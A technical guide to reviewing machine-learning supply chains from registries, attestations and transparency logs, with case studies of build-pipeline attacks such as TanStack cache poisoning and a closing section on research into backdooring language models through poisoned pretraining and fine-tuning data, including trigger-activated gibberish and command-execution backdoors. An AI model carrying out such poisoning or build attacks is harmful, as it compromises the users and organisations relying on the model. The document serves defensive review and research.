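# Assessing the Security of Machine-Learning Model Supply Chains from Registries, Attestation Logs and Release Manifests

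## The records of a model pipeline and what they can prove

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers called weights. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly as it processes a large body of data. The finished weights are stored in files, often many gigabytes in size, which a user loads to run the model. The model's supply chain is everything those files depend on before they reach the user: the data, the source code, outside software packages, the computers that did the training, and the websites and volunteers that distribute the files. Security engineers use the term "artifact" for any file that the chain consumes or produces.

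An attacker can interfere at any stage of the pipeline, such as by adding harmful examples to the data or swapping a weights file after its upload. The damage is hard to see afterwards because an altered weights file is still a long list of numbers. A hospital or government department that wants to install the model usually can't retrain it to check whether it is sound, but it can read the supply chain's records. In a read-only review, the reviewer may inspect these records but may not change, run or rebuild anything.

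### From the data to the user's machine

Suppose a company trains a language model and offers it for free download. Its data team gathers web pages, licensed books and public datasets and, if it is careful, writes a training-data inventory listing those sources and their versions. The contents at a web address can change the next day, so a good inventory also includes a digest of each dataset, a short fingerprint computed from the contents.

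*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) lists the ingredients of a model as datasets, the model's source code, machine-learning frameworks and, optionally, an earlier pretrained model that the new one builds on. The record for the source code is the version-control history, in which each change (a commit) carries an author's name and a date. The record for the frameworks is a file that lists the packages the code needs. The company's developers write both records, though strangers write many of the packages. Developers can pin a package, which means naming it by digest or commit instead of by a version label, so that its publisher cannot change what the company's machines fetch.

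During the training run, the company's own training program writes a configuration file, a log of the model's error, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights. If the company rents its computers, the cloud provider keeps separate job and billing records, which can confirm that a large computation took place but not what it computed. A few experimental systems use trusted hardware to sign a record of which program ran.

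The company's staff or an outside laboratory evaluates the model and produces a report of test scores. Unless the report includes the digest of the tested weights, nothing links it to the files that users eventually get, and the scores might come from a checkpoint saved three weeks earlier.

Next the company uploads the weights to a model registry, a service that stores models with their versions, descriptions and access rights. The registry logs which account uploaded which files and when, and the company writes the description, usually called a model card. Maruseac and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that nothing on public hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended during training.

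The company may publish a release manifest, a signed list of the released files and their digests. An automated system often packages the release by following a CI/CD workflow, a configuration file with instructions for building, testing and publishing. The system's operator can have it issue a signed account of each build, and the operator of a public log may then record that account.

Fewer records are usually available once a model reaches the user's machine. The download tool may have compared digests, and the user's employer may keep a deployment log, but a reviewer seldom gets to see either. Many users never download the original files. They fetch a quantized copy, in which someone has stored the weights at lower precision so that the model can run on a laptop. That copy is a new file with a new digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure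 AI (CoSAI), calls for a new signature from whoever makes such a copy.

Most of those who write the records in this trail work for the company. The exceptions are the cloud provider, the outside evaluator, the registry, the build service and the log operator. A reviewer should mark which entries come from these outside parties, because the company would have to deceive them or enlist their help to falsify its account.

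### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a digest of fixed size. The widely used SHA-256 returns 32 bytes, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one bit of a 50-gigabyte weights file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 digest. A reviewer who has the file and a digest from a reliable source can therefore recompute the digest and compare the two. If they match, the reviewer's file has the same bytes as the file the source hashed.

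The weak point of using a digest to detect tampering is that the digest must come from a reliable source. If it is on the same web page as the download, an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the digest too.

To sign files digitally, a publisher generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. For each file, the publisher's software computes a digest and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, which is a short string of bytes. A verifier recomputes the digest and runs a checking algorithm on the digest, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the file has not changed since signing and the signature came from the matching private key.

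The verifier still has to know whose key it is. A certificate authority can establish this by signing a certificate that ties the public key to a name. The name can be trusted only while the private key stays secret, since anyone who steals the key can sign malicious files in the owner's name. CoSAI describes short-lived certificates, like those of the open-source signing project Sigstore, as the emerging answer to leaked keys.

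A signature can reveal only changes made between signing and checking. If a company signs a model at publication, a malicious employee could have altered the weights after training but before the upload, and the altered file would carry a valid signature. CoSAI makes this point and recommends signing as close as possible to the creation of the weights, then checking again just before loading them into memory. Signing does not protect users whose download tools skip the check, so CoSAI's further claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering the model is too strong.

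### Attestations

A bare signature has no content of its own. The signer may mean "we made this file", or "we tested this file and found it fit for use", and nothing in the signature distinguishes the two. SLSA's *Software attestations* describes it as a single bit of metadata, whose meaning signer and verifier have to settle between themselves. (SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard that grades how trustworthy build records are.)

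An attestation states explicitly what its signer claims about an artifact. In the SLSA model, its outer envelope holds a message and a signature. The message is a statement with a subject, which identifies the artifacts, and a predicate, which contains information about them. If the predicate describes how the artifacts were made, including the build command and the dependencies, the attestation is a provenance record.

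The word "attestation" has competing meanings, which cause confusion. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, quotes two official definitions. In one, hardware supplies signed measurements that the requester then validates. In the other, an organisation decides that something meets a set of requirements and issues a statement saying so. A vendor who writes "attested" in a brochure could mean either of these, or a signed build record, so a reviewer should ask which.

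A reviewer also has to check which artifact an attestation covers, called its subject. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the format that SLSA recommends for statements, software matches subjects purely by digest, and the file name is optional. A genuine attestation for last month's weights therefore does not apply to a different file published this month under the same name. A subject may also carry digests from several hash functions, and agreement on any one of them counts as a match. A reviewer has to rule out broken functions such as MD5 beforehand, because an attacker could otherwise forge a match on the weakest one.

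The blog Engineer in Tokyo shows how this works on GitHub. The automated build obtains a certificate that lists the repository, the workflow file, a commit and the kind of machine used (in the example, one that GitHub hosts). The build system then generates a provenance statement, signs it with the private key that matches the certificate, and stores the statement and signature together in GitHub's attestation store. Because a workflow signs the statement instead of a person, anyone who can change the workflow can influence what it signs.

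Even when the commit and workflow in such a statement are correct, an attack can get past it through the build cache, where a build system keeps files from earlier builds, such as downloaded packages and compiled components, to save time. In cache poisoning, an attacker plants altered files there so that a later, legitimate build picks them up. Birkholz and colleagues list tampering with the build cache among the threats to the build stage.

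### Transparency logs

Signatures and attestations do not stop a company from giving two customers different signed statements or discarding a statement that has become embarrassing. A transparency log, an append-only public record of signed statements, makes both harder.

In the design by Birkholz and colleagues, the signer submits a statement to the log. The operator checks the signature and any further conditions in a published policy, adds the statement, and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. In older logs of website certificates, the operator first returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed delay, so a reviewer who holds only the promise should still ask for proof that the entry was added.

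The proofs rest on a Merkle tree, a structure in which hashes of hashes commit to an entire list. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define it for certificate logs. With four entries it looks like this:

```
               k                  root
            /     \
          g         h
         / \       / \
        a   b     c   d           leaf hashes
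        |   |     |   |
        1   2     3   4           entries
```

The log software hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It joins a and b and hashes the pair to get g, does the same with c and d to get h, and finally hashes g with h to get the root, k. With H for the hash function and || for joining strings of bytes, the calculation for the left side and the root is:

```
a = H(0x00 || entry 1)
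b = H(0x00 || entry 2)
g = H(0x01 || a || b)
k = H(0x01 || g || h)
```

The extra byte at the front, 0x00 for an entry and 0x01 for a pair, prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Each hash depends on everything beneath it, so changing any entry changes k.

Suppose entry 4 is the company's attestation for its weights, and the reviewer wants to check that it is in the log. The operator supplies an inclusion proof, in this case the two hashes c and g. The reviewer hashes entry 4 to get d, hashes c with d to get h, and hashes g with h. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the tree. The reviewer doesn't need entries 1 to 3. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* also describes logs in which the server only supplies stored hashes and the reader's own machine recomputes the root,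 so the reader doesn't have to trust the server for the result.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof for one entry, so a log of 2^30 entries (about 1.07 billion) needs 30 hashes. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) used SHA-256 in the original design. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof takes 960 bytes.

A consistency proof lets a reviewer check that the operator hasn't rewritten earlier entries. Suppose the reviewer saved the root, g, when the log held only entries 1 and 2. The operator now presents k as the root for four entries and supplies a single hash, h. The reviewer hashes g with h and gets k, which shows that the first two entries are still there, unaltered and in the same order. If the operator had changed entry 2, the new tree would contain a different hash in place of g. To pass the check, the operator would then have to find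 a value that combines with the old g to give the new root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Consistency proofs are also small, with at most ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes for n entries, or 31 for the log of 2^30 entries.

Neither proof catches an operator who shows one log to the reviewer and a different one to everybody else. The two published versions of the certificate design differ on how serious this problem is. The 2013 version states confidently that people could detect a split log by comparing roots. The 2021 version states that its mechanisms fail against a log that presents inconsistent views, so users have to treat the log as a trusted third party until better tools exist. The later position seems right for a reviewer working alone, because someone who visits the log once sees only one version of it and needs another reader's root for comparison. A company can help by registering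 the same statement with several independent logs, which Birkholz and colleagues allow.

Logs also don't stop anyone from entering a false statement. They make it findable, but someone has to look for it. OpenSSF's talk *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026) lists "Someone will verify it" as one of the conditions of accountability. For models, the obvious person to check is the publisher, who can search the log for statements in its name that it never made.

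### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls a model "verified" may mean that the file is unchanged, that it came from a named party, that the stated process produced it, or that it behaves as intended. CoSAI sorts claims about models into three kinds (integrity, provenance and other properties) and attaches the claimant's identity to each. That identity is worth treating as a separate claim because it can be wrong even when the file is intact, as when someone signs a file with a stolen key.

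| Record | File unchanged | From a named party | Made by the stated process | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest from a reliable source | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signature on the file | Yes, between signing and checking | Yes, if the key was secure | No | No |
| Provenance attestation | Yes, if the digest matches | Identifies the attester | The attester's account of it | No |
| Log entry with inclusion proof | Fixes the logged digest | Makes the signer's statement public | Adds no evidence of its own | No |
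| Training-data inventory | For datasets with digests | No | Covers the data inputs only | Weak hints |
| Signed evaluation report | Only if it includes the digest | Identifies the evaluator | No | For the tests actually run |

The first two columns depend on mathematics and good key management, and a competent reviewer can settle them in an afternoon. The third column also depends on the signer's word, because a provenance attestation is a claim made by its signer. CoSAI writes that once the signature checks out, consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation", but this assumes they have already decided to trust the signer. Birkholz and colleagues are more careful, noting that issuers can make false statements on purpose or by accident and that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement. An attestation's reliability therefore depends on who issues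 it. One from a build service with no stake in the model is more reliable than one from the company's own laptop, although a poisoned cache can make either inaccurate.

Records provide little evidence for the fourth column. CoSAI concedes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, since these depend on the training process and the data. A signature on a benchmark score establishes who reported the score. The score covers only the questions on the test, so it will not reveal a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase) if no question contains the phrase. An honest company that unknowingly trained on poisoned data could produce flawless records at every step, and users would receive the compromised model exactly as the company made it.

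### The limits of reading

In a read-only review, the reviewer may hash a copy of the weights, check signatures, and recompute a log's root from its full list of entries, since none of this alters the system or runs the model. The reviewer may not prompt the model, repeat the training, rebuild a package from source, or plant a harmless alteration to see whether an alarm goes off.

Birkholz and colleagues define an auditor's role that comes close to this. Anyone with read access can replay a log's history and pinpoint inconsistencies, and the operator has to keep enough material available for an auditor to repeat the checks made at registration. This is a strong guarantee about the log, but it does not establish that the entries are true. The operator need not even be able to read them, because signers may encrypt them.

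The reviewer also sees only what somebody recorded and kept. When a statement is too large or too sensitive to send, the company signing it may log only a hash and keep the text. The log proves that the company committed to a particular text by a certain time. To read that text, the reviewer has to ask the company for it, and the hash doesn't help if the company has lost the text or won't share it.

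Worse, the party under review often decides what goes on record. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can refuse to register statements or submit only some of them, and they advise users to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted log. This works for favourable statements, which a company wants people to accept, but not for a failed safety test that the company never registered, because the log does not show that anything is missing. Missing records are easier to notice where the rules require one for every event, such as an attestation for each build, because reviewers can check for builds without one.

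The time on a log entry shows when it was registered, and entries may not appear in the order their authors signed them. If a company wrote and registered an account of its January training run in June, the log would correctly date the account to June but would provide no evidence about what happened in January.

A reviewer can compare records from different writers. If the digest in the outside laboratory's report differs from the digest in the release manifest, the laboratory tested a different file from the one listed in the manifest. If the registry logged the upload two days before the training log ends, the uploaded weights cannot be the product of the full run. Contradictions like these can refute a company's account. How much agreement raises confidence depends on how independent the writers were, and it raises confidence only slightly if the company wrote every record itself.

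## Build workflows and attestation logs: the Ultralytics and TanStack attacks

The software packages in a model's supply chain are usually released through an automated process. When someone changes a project's code, a service such as GitHub Actions starts a temporary machine, called a runner, that carries out the CI/CD workflow stored in the project's repository. Python packages mostly go to the Python Package Index (PyPI) and JavaScript packages to npm. Attackers exploited this process at the vision library Ultralytics in December 2024 and at the web-development project TanStack in May 2026, and in both cases malicious packages carried genuine attestations.

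Publishing to these indexes used to require an API token, a password-like string that works until someone revokes it. Many projects now use trusted publishing instead. The project owner registers a repository and the name of a workflow file with the index. When that workflow runs, GitHub can issue it a short-lived identity token, which the index accepts in place of the API token. Releases published this way normally come with a provenance attestation.

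### Two waves of malicious releases at Ultralytics

Ultralytics publishes software that detects objects in images, and many image-generation tools depend on it. On 4 December 2024 an account named openimbot opened two draft pull requests (proposed code changes). Snyk traces the break-in to a workflow that ran on incoming pull requests with the project's privileges and inserted the submitter's text into a command without making it safe. This let the submitter run code on an Ultralytics runner.

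Four malicious versions of the library followed. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* describes how PyPI staff and outside researchers looked up the earliest ones in Sigstore's transparency log and PyPI's provenance records. The attestations were valid and showed that the project's usual GitHub workflow had published the packages. An attacker could not have produced these attestations with only a stolen API token. The malicious code was either in the source repository or added during the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had targeted the build cache.

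A reviewer can often distinguish those two possibilities without running anything, by comparing the published package with the source at the attested commit. A Python library is mostly readable text, so lines that are in the package but not in the commit suggest that the build added them. The comparison is much harder for compiled packages.

The later malicious releases had no attestations, and no activity in the source repository matched them. PyPI concluded that the attacker had used an unrevoked API token. The token was still available to the workflow and may have been left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing.

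The missing attestations were informative only because Ultralytics normally published with them, so a reviewer first has to establish a project's usual pattern. Installation tools did not compare releases with that pattern in 2024. PyPI hoped that future tools would record each package's expected provenance and show at installation when a release departed from it.

The attestations helped investigators but did not protect people who had already installed the first malicious versions. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* reports that a release intended to fix the problem was also compromised. A new release from the same pipeline deserves no more trust than the one it replaces until someone has found the cause.

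### Correct attestations on TanStack's malware

TanStack is a family of open-source packages for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions on npm, two for each of 42 TanStack packages. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces an account that Tanner Linsley, one of the maintainers, wrote the same day.

That morning, an outsider had opened a pull request that claimed to simplify part of the build. One of TanStack's workflows built pull requests to measure how they would change the size of the finished packages. It ran the outsider's code on a TanStack runner without waiting for a maintainer's approval, and the code put altered files into the project's cache. At 11:31 the attacker emptied and closed the pull request, but the cache entry stayed. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release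 workflow. Its runner restored the poisoned cache, and malware in the cache took the identity token from the runner's memory and used it to upload packages directly to npm.

OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that npm accepted the attacker's uploads under TanStack's legitimate trusted-publisher identity. The attacker had not stolen an npm token or edited the release workflow. The attestations correctly identified a GitHub-hosted runner, the TanStack/router repository, the file release.yml and the main branch. A reviewer comparing these fields with those of a genuine release would have found no difference.

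The malware collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and private keys from each machine that installed it. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same infection. By 12 May, trackers cited in NewMaxx (2026), *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, listed at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions across npm and PyPI, and the counts were still changing. The affected packages included the JavaScript and Python client libraries of the model developer Mistral AI, which programs use to call Mistral's models and which contain no weights. Such packages endanger a model's supply chain because a machine used for training or release might install one and leak the credentials that protect the weights.

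A read-only reviewer can check for this malware. The OSV advisory explains how to download a package archive without running its installation scripts, then search its manifest for one telltale dependency and its folder for a large undeclared file. The check depends on somebody having already identified the malware, so a reviewer looking at the same packages at 19:25 that evening would not have known what to search for.

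### The dispute over "Level 3" provenance

SLSA grades builds on a scale called the Build Track. The levels are cumulative:

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies provenance describing how it built the package | Helps catch mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and authenticates the provenance | Stops an impostor from claiming a repository they don't control |
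| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets out of their reach | Stops one build from corrupting another or taking the signing identity |

Several reports on the TanStack attack said the malicious packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". If so, the highest level of the Build Track had failed to stop a well-known kind of attack.

The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the platform had not met Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2. At Level 3, a build must not be able to plant entries in another build's cache, reach the platform's secrets or influence a later build's environment. The TanStack attack broke all three rules, and a platform that enforced them would have blocked the poisoned cache.

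The SLSA project is right on this point, though it has an interest in defending its standard. Its rules prohibit cache poisoning between builds, so a platform where that happened did not comply. Build provenance identifies the builder, but readers have to find out separately which level that builder meets, which explains the mistaken label. Reviewers should therefore name the builder and its assessor in their reports, instead of copying a level from a vendor's announcement.

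The reply also includes several concessions about Level 3. SLSA does not assess whether a workflow's trigger is safe, and the attacker got in through the trigger. Level 3 also does not establish that the source code is harmless. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by calling a shared, reusable workflow instead of its own build instructions, which moves the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. A reviewer then has to read the shared workflow too.

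SLSA version 1.2 has a separate Source Track, which covers how a commit entered the repository: whether the branch was protected, whether the project met its review requirements and which identities took part. A user can require evidence from both the Build and Source Tracks before accepting a package. This would help against a hijacked maintainer account or a malicious change that got past review. It would probably not have caught the TanStack releases, because the commit that triggered them was a maintainer's merge of a genuine fix and the malware came from the cache.

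An independent rebuilder, which builds the same source on its own machines, would provide better evidence because the poisoned cache would not have reached those machines. If the project's builds were reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same bytes, the rebuilder's package would have differed from the one on npm. A read-only reviewer can compare the rebuilder's published digests with those on npm.

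### Failed runs that published packages

GitHub recorded both of the runs that released the malware as failures. The malware had broken TanStack's tests, so GitHub skipped the step that normally publishes the packages. The malware uploaded its own packages anyway. The times in the postmortem that traeai reposted show how close together the events were:

| Event (11 May 2026, UTC) | First run | Second run |
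|---|---|---|
| Release run starts | 19:15:44 | 19:16:22 |
| npm receives malicious packages | 19:20:39 | 19:26:14 |
| Run ends with status "failure" | 19:20:47 | 19:26:20 |

npm kept the publication times and GitHub kept the run results. Each set of records looked unremarkable by itself, since packages appear on npm all day and tests fail all the time. Together they showed that new packages had come from runs whose publishing step never ran. A reviewer could have found the contradiction without knowing anything about the malware.

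The attestations could not include each run's final status, because the attacker published the packages six to eight seconds before the run ended. SLSA notes that standard verification tools do not look up the status afterwards, and estimates that an alert on publications from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. An alert at the end of the first run would have come about five and a half minutes before the second batch of packages appeared. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who opened a public report at about 19:50.

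This signal has limits. A legitimate run can publish a package properly and then fail at a later step, such as posting an announcement, so a reviewer should check whether the publishing step itself ran. The signal also depended on the attacker's carelessness. TanStack's maintainers say they were lucky that the tests broke, and that malware that didn't break them could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

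### Warning signs in the workflow files

A reviewer who had read TanStack's workflow files before May 2026 could have seen the danger. The two files that mattered looked roughly like this:

```
bundle-size.yml                       release.yml

trigger: pull_request_target          trigger: change to the main branch
                                      permission: id-token: write

1. fetch the outsider's code          1. restore tools from the cache
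2. set up tools, with the cache       2. build and test
3. build the outsider's code          3. publish if the tests pass
4. save the cache on finishing
```

Each file has a sensible purpose, and the problem appears only when someone reads them together. Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) traces the path through both files with a tool that maps how workflows connect. The analysis came after the attack, but every link it needed was in publicly readable configuration.

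Five settings deserve a reviewer's attention:

| What to look for | Why it is dangerous | Role in the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A `pull_request_target` trigger in a workflow that runs the submitter's code or text | An outsider gets the project's privileges | Way in at both projects |
| A cache shared by test and release workflows | Files from an untrusted run can enter a release | Carried the attack at both projects |
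| Broad token permissions, such as `id-token: write` for a whole workflow | Any code in the workflow can obtain a publishing identity | Let the TanStack malware publish |
| Outside actions named by a tag or branch | Their owners can change what runs | Present at TanStack, but not used |
| API tokens left over in a project with trusted publishing | A thief can publish without the workflow | Second wave at Ultralytics |

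The trigger in the top row is the first to look for. GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger can hold an unknown contributor's code until a maintainer approves it, and at TanStack it did hold the attacker's code in a different workflow. The `pull_request_target` trigger skips that approval and runs in the context of the main project, which is reasonable for labelling a pull request but not for building a stranger's code. GitHub had warned about this trigger for years, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, and TanStack's maintainers admitted that they had never audited their use of it. At Ultralytics, according to Wiz, someone had already reported a similar flaw in a workflow in another of its repositories.

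The cache is harder to judge from the files, because a reviewer also has to know the platform's rules. The developer who wrote TanStack's size-measuring workflow had seen the risk and left a comment saying that the job should stay untrusted, with read-only permissions. But GitHub's permission setting does not govern cache writes, and a `pull_request_target` run shares its cache with the main branch. A reviewer who relied on the comment and the read-only setting would have approved the file.

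Narrower token permissions would have only partly helped at TanStack. If a separate publishing job is the only one that can request an identity token, malware in the build job can't take the token. It could still alter the package that the build passes on, and the publishing job would then release the altered package with a normal log.

A leftover token may not be visible. A workflow file shows the name of a secret it uses but not the secret's value, age or last use. If a project publishes without a PyPI token but a workflow file refers to one, a reviewer can ask the maintainers whether they have revoked it. If a token stays unused while releases continue through trusted publishing, PyPI considers that a strong sign that the project no longer needs it.

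Software can do much of this reading. William Woodruff's scanner, zizmor, examines GitHub workflow files without running them. His *Static analysis for GitHub Actions* lists problems including unsafe insertion of outsiders' text, excessive permissions and leaked credentials. In *Linting GitHub workflows for escalation-of-privilege vulnerabilities*, nickodell (2024), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, repeated Woodruff's claim that zizmor would have found the Ultralytics flaw, but had not tested it.

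A scan can also find nothing because the scanner misread the file. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) describes four bugs in how zizmor handled anchors, a shorthand for reusing part of a configuration file. One could crash the scanner or make it report a problem in the wrong place. Trail of Bits fixed all four, but a reviewer should still record the scanner's version and any files it failed to process.

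After the attack, TanStack switched off its caches, pinned every action to a fixed commit and planned to make zizmor a compulsory check. It replaced the `pull_request_target` trigger with `workflow_run`, which GitHub recommends but which also needs care. In August 2026, *Disable automatic caching for sensitive events* (Stillhammer, 2026) turned off automatic caching in a workflow tool for both triggers, as well as for releases and tagged versions. Projects can override this with an explicit setting, so a reviewer should look for the override.

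### What the workflow files do not show

A reviewer needs records beyond the workflow file to learn what happened when a runner executed it. TanStack's file called a setup action from another repository, and that action called GitHub's caching action, so the file did not mention the cache directly. The maintainers' postmortem listed as an open question whether the setup step had used the cache, which they planned to check in the run's logs.

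The files do not record the contents of the cache either. An anonymous blog post, trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write*, claims that GitHub keeps no log of cache writes. That seems too strong as the title puts it, because TanStack's maintainers could give the poisoned entry's name, its size of 1.1 gigabytes and the minute when GitHub saved it. But an entry's name and size do not reveal what is inside it, and the poisoned entry had exactly the name that the release workflow expected.

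Visible history can also be misleading. According to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, the pull request showed no commits and no altered files after the attacker's last change. SafeDep also found three pushes shortly after midnight on 11 May, which may have been practice runs. Each push started the vulnerable workflow, but the maintainers' timeline omits all three and skips from the evening of 10 May to the pull request the next morning. A reviewer who wants the full sequence needs the platform's event records, because the pull request page shows only the final state.

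Some of the most important controls are in account settings that outsiders can't see. GitHub lets a project define an "environment", a set of conditions that a job must meet before it can publish, such as approval by a named person or a restriction to certain branches. A workflow file may include the environment's name, but GitHub stores the conditions separately. The package index also has its own trusted-publishing settings. A reviewer should ask for an export of both, because a file that appears to require approval may refer to an environment with no conditions.

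### LiteLLM, Red Hat and OpenAI

Three other incidents in 2026 each add something to look for in a configuration.

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call language models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI attributes the attack to an API token that leaked through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. Attackers had compromised Trivy days earlier using one of Trivy's own tokens, which Akamai traces to another misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow.

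Jobs should have access only to the secrets they need. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that one of LiteLLM's test jobs installed the scanner Trivy without specifying a version, and that the job had access to more than 230 secrets that a scanner doesn't need, including the credentials for publishing on PyPI. A reviewer could have flagged the job beforehand, but the attacker may not have used it. Dangerous settings justify checking the logs but don't prove how an attack happened. Boost Security checked the logs for a sample of runs between 19 and 24 March, and all of them had installed a clean version of Trivy. The attacker may have reached the credentials through a developer's machine or a different job, but Boost Security regards the route as unconfirmed.

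The malicious LiteLLM versions also had no matching release tags in the project's GitHub repository. Reviewers could check for missing tags, much as they could check for missing attestations at Ultralytics, and the tag check works even for a project that doesn't use attestations.

In the Red Hat case, the attestations themselves contained the warning. On 1 June an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 of the company's npm packages. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that the attacker pushed a counterfeit workflow to temporary branches, some of which existed for about a second, without touching the protected main branch. npm accepted the packages because the workflow's filename matched the registered one. npm does not check the branch, and a project can restrict which branches can publish only by requiring a GitHub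 environment, which Red Hat apparently had not done. Boost Security inferred this from the successful uploads without seeing the settings, and published its analysis while the investigation was still under way.

The provenance for the Red Hat packages was valid and accurate, and it included the name of the temporary branch, such as "oidc-61fff775", which does not look like a release branch. A reviewer who compared this branch with the project's usual release branch would have rejected the package, but checking only the repository would not have revealed a problem. Comparing branches would not have helped at TanStack, where the malware came from the main branch. npm later removed the Red Hat packages, but reviewers can still read the attestations in Sigstore's log.

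On 31 March, a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. The workflow had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. OpenAI replaced the certificate, although its *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not obtain it. The document gives the root cause as a misconfigured workflow, which used a changeable tag instead of a fixed commit and did not set a minimum age for new packages.

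A minimum age makes the installer ignore any version uploaded to the index too recently, which gives researchers time to find malware. PyPI suggests three days as an example. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about two and a half hours. pnpm (2025) reports that removing the packages took a similar time in a September 2025 attack on npm and about 12 hours in another that November. A three-day wait would have been long enough in all three cases. It also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that identifies the updates a project needs sooner.

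A minimum age is most useful together with a lock file, which fixes both the version and the digest of every package. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations during the attack fetched whatever version was newest. Reviewers should check whether the list they have been given includes digests, because the common command `pip freeze` records names and versions but no digests.

OpenAI began to introduce minimum package ages after the Axios incident, but had not finished when the TanStack malware reached two employees' computers in May. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that those computers did not yet have the new settings, which would have blocked the download. The malware took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained signing certificates, so the company had to replace its certificates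 again. OpenAI reports no misuse of the stolen credentials and no changes to its published software, though these are its own findings, made with an unnamed outside forensics firm. To confirm that a setting like this is in force, a reviewer needs both the configuration file and an inventory of the machines that have the setting.

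## Training-data inventories: the 250-document poisoning experiment

An attacker who can't reach a project's build system may still be able to poison its training data by planting harmful examples in it, because language models learn mostly from public web pages and anyone can publish one. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested. Earlier research usually assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. For a large model, even 0.1 percent can mean hundreds of thousands of documents.

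### The experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They increased the amount of training text with model size, using about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or part of a word), so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

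A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger is present means the text is visibly degraded.

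With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at all four model sizes. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. "Near-constant" is a fair description, although Anthropic's charts show that 250 documents affected the smallest model latest and least, and that the four curves overlap closely only at 500.

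Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B poisoned examples that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In a separate test, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

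### Later experiments with more dangerous behaviour

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful backdoor in models that operate a computer's command line. The trigger makes the model download and run a script that the attacker controls. The team trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then put each through three stages of clean post-training.

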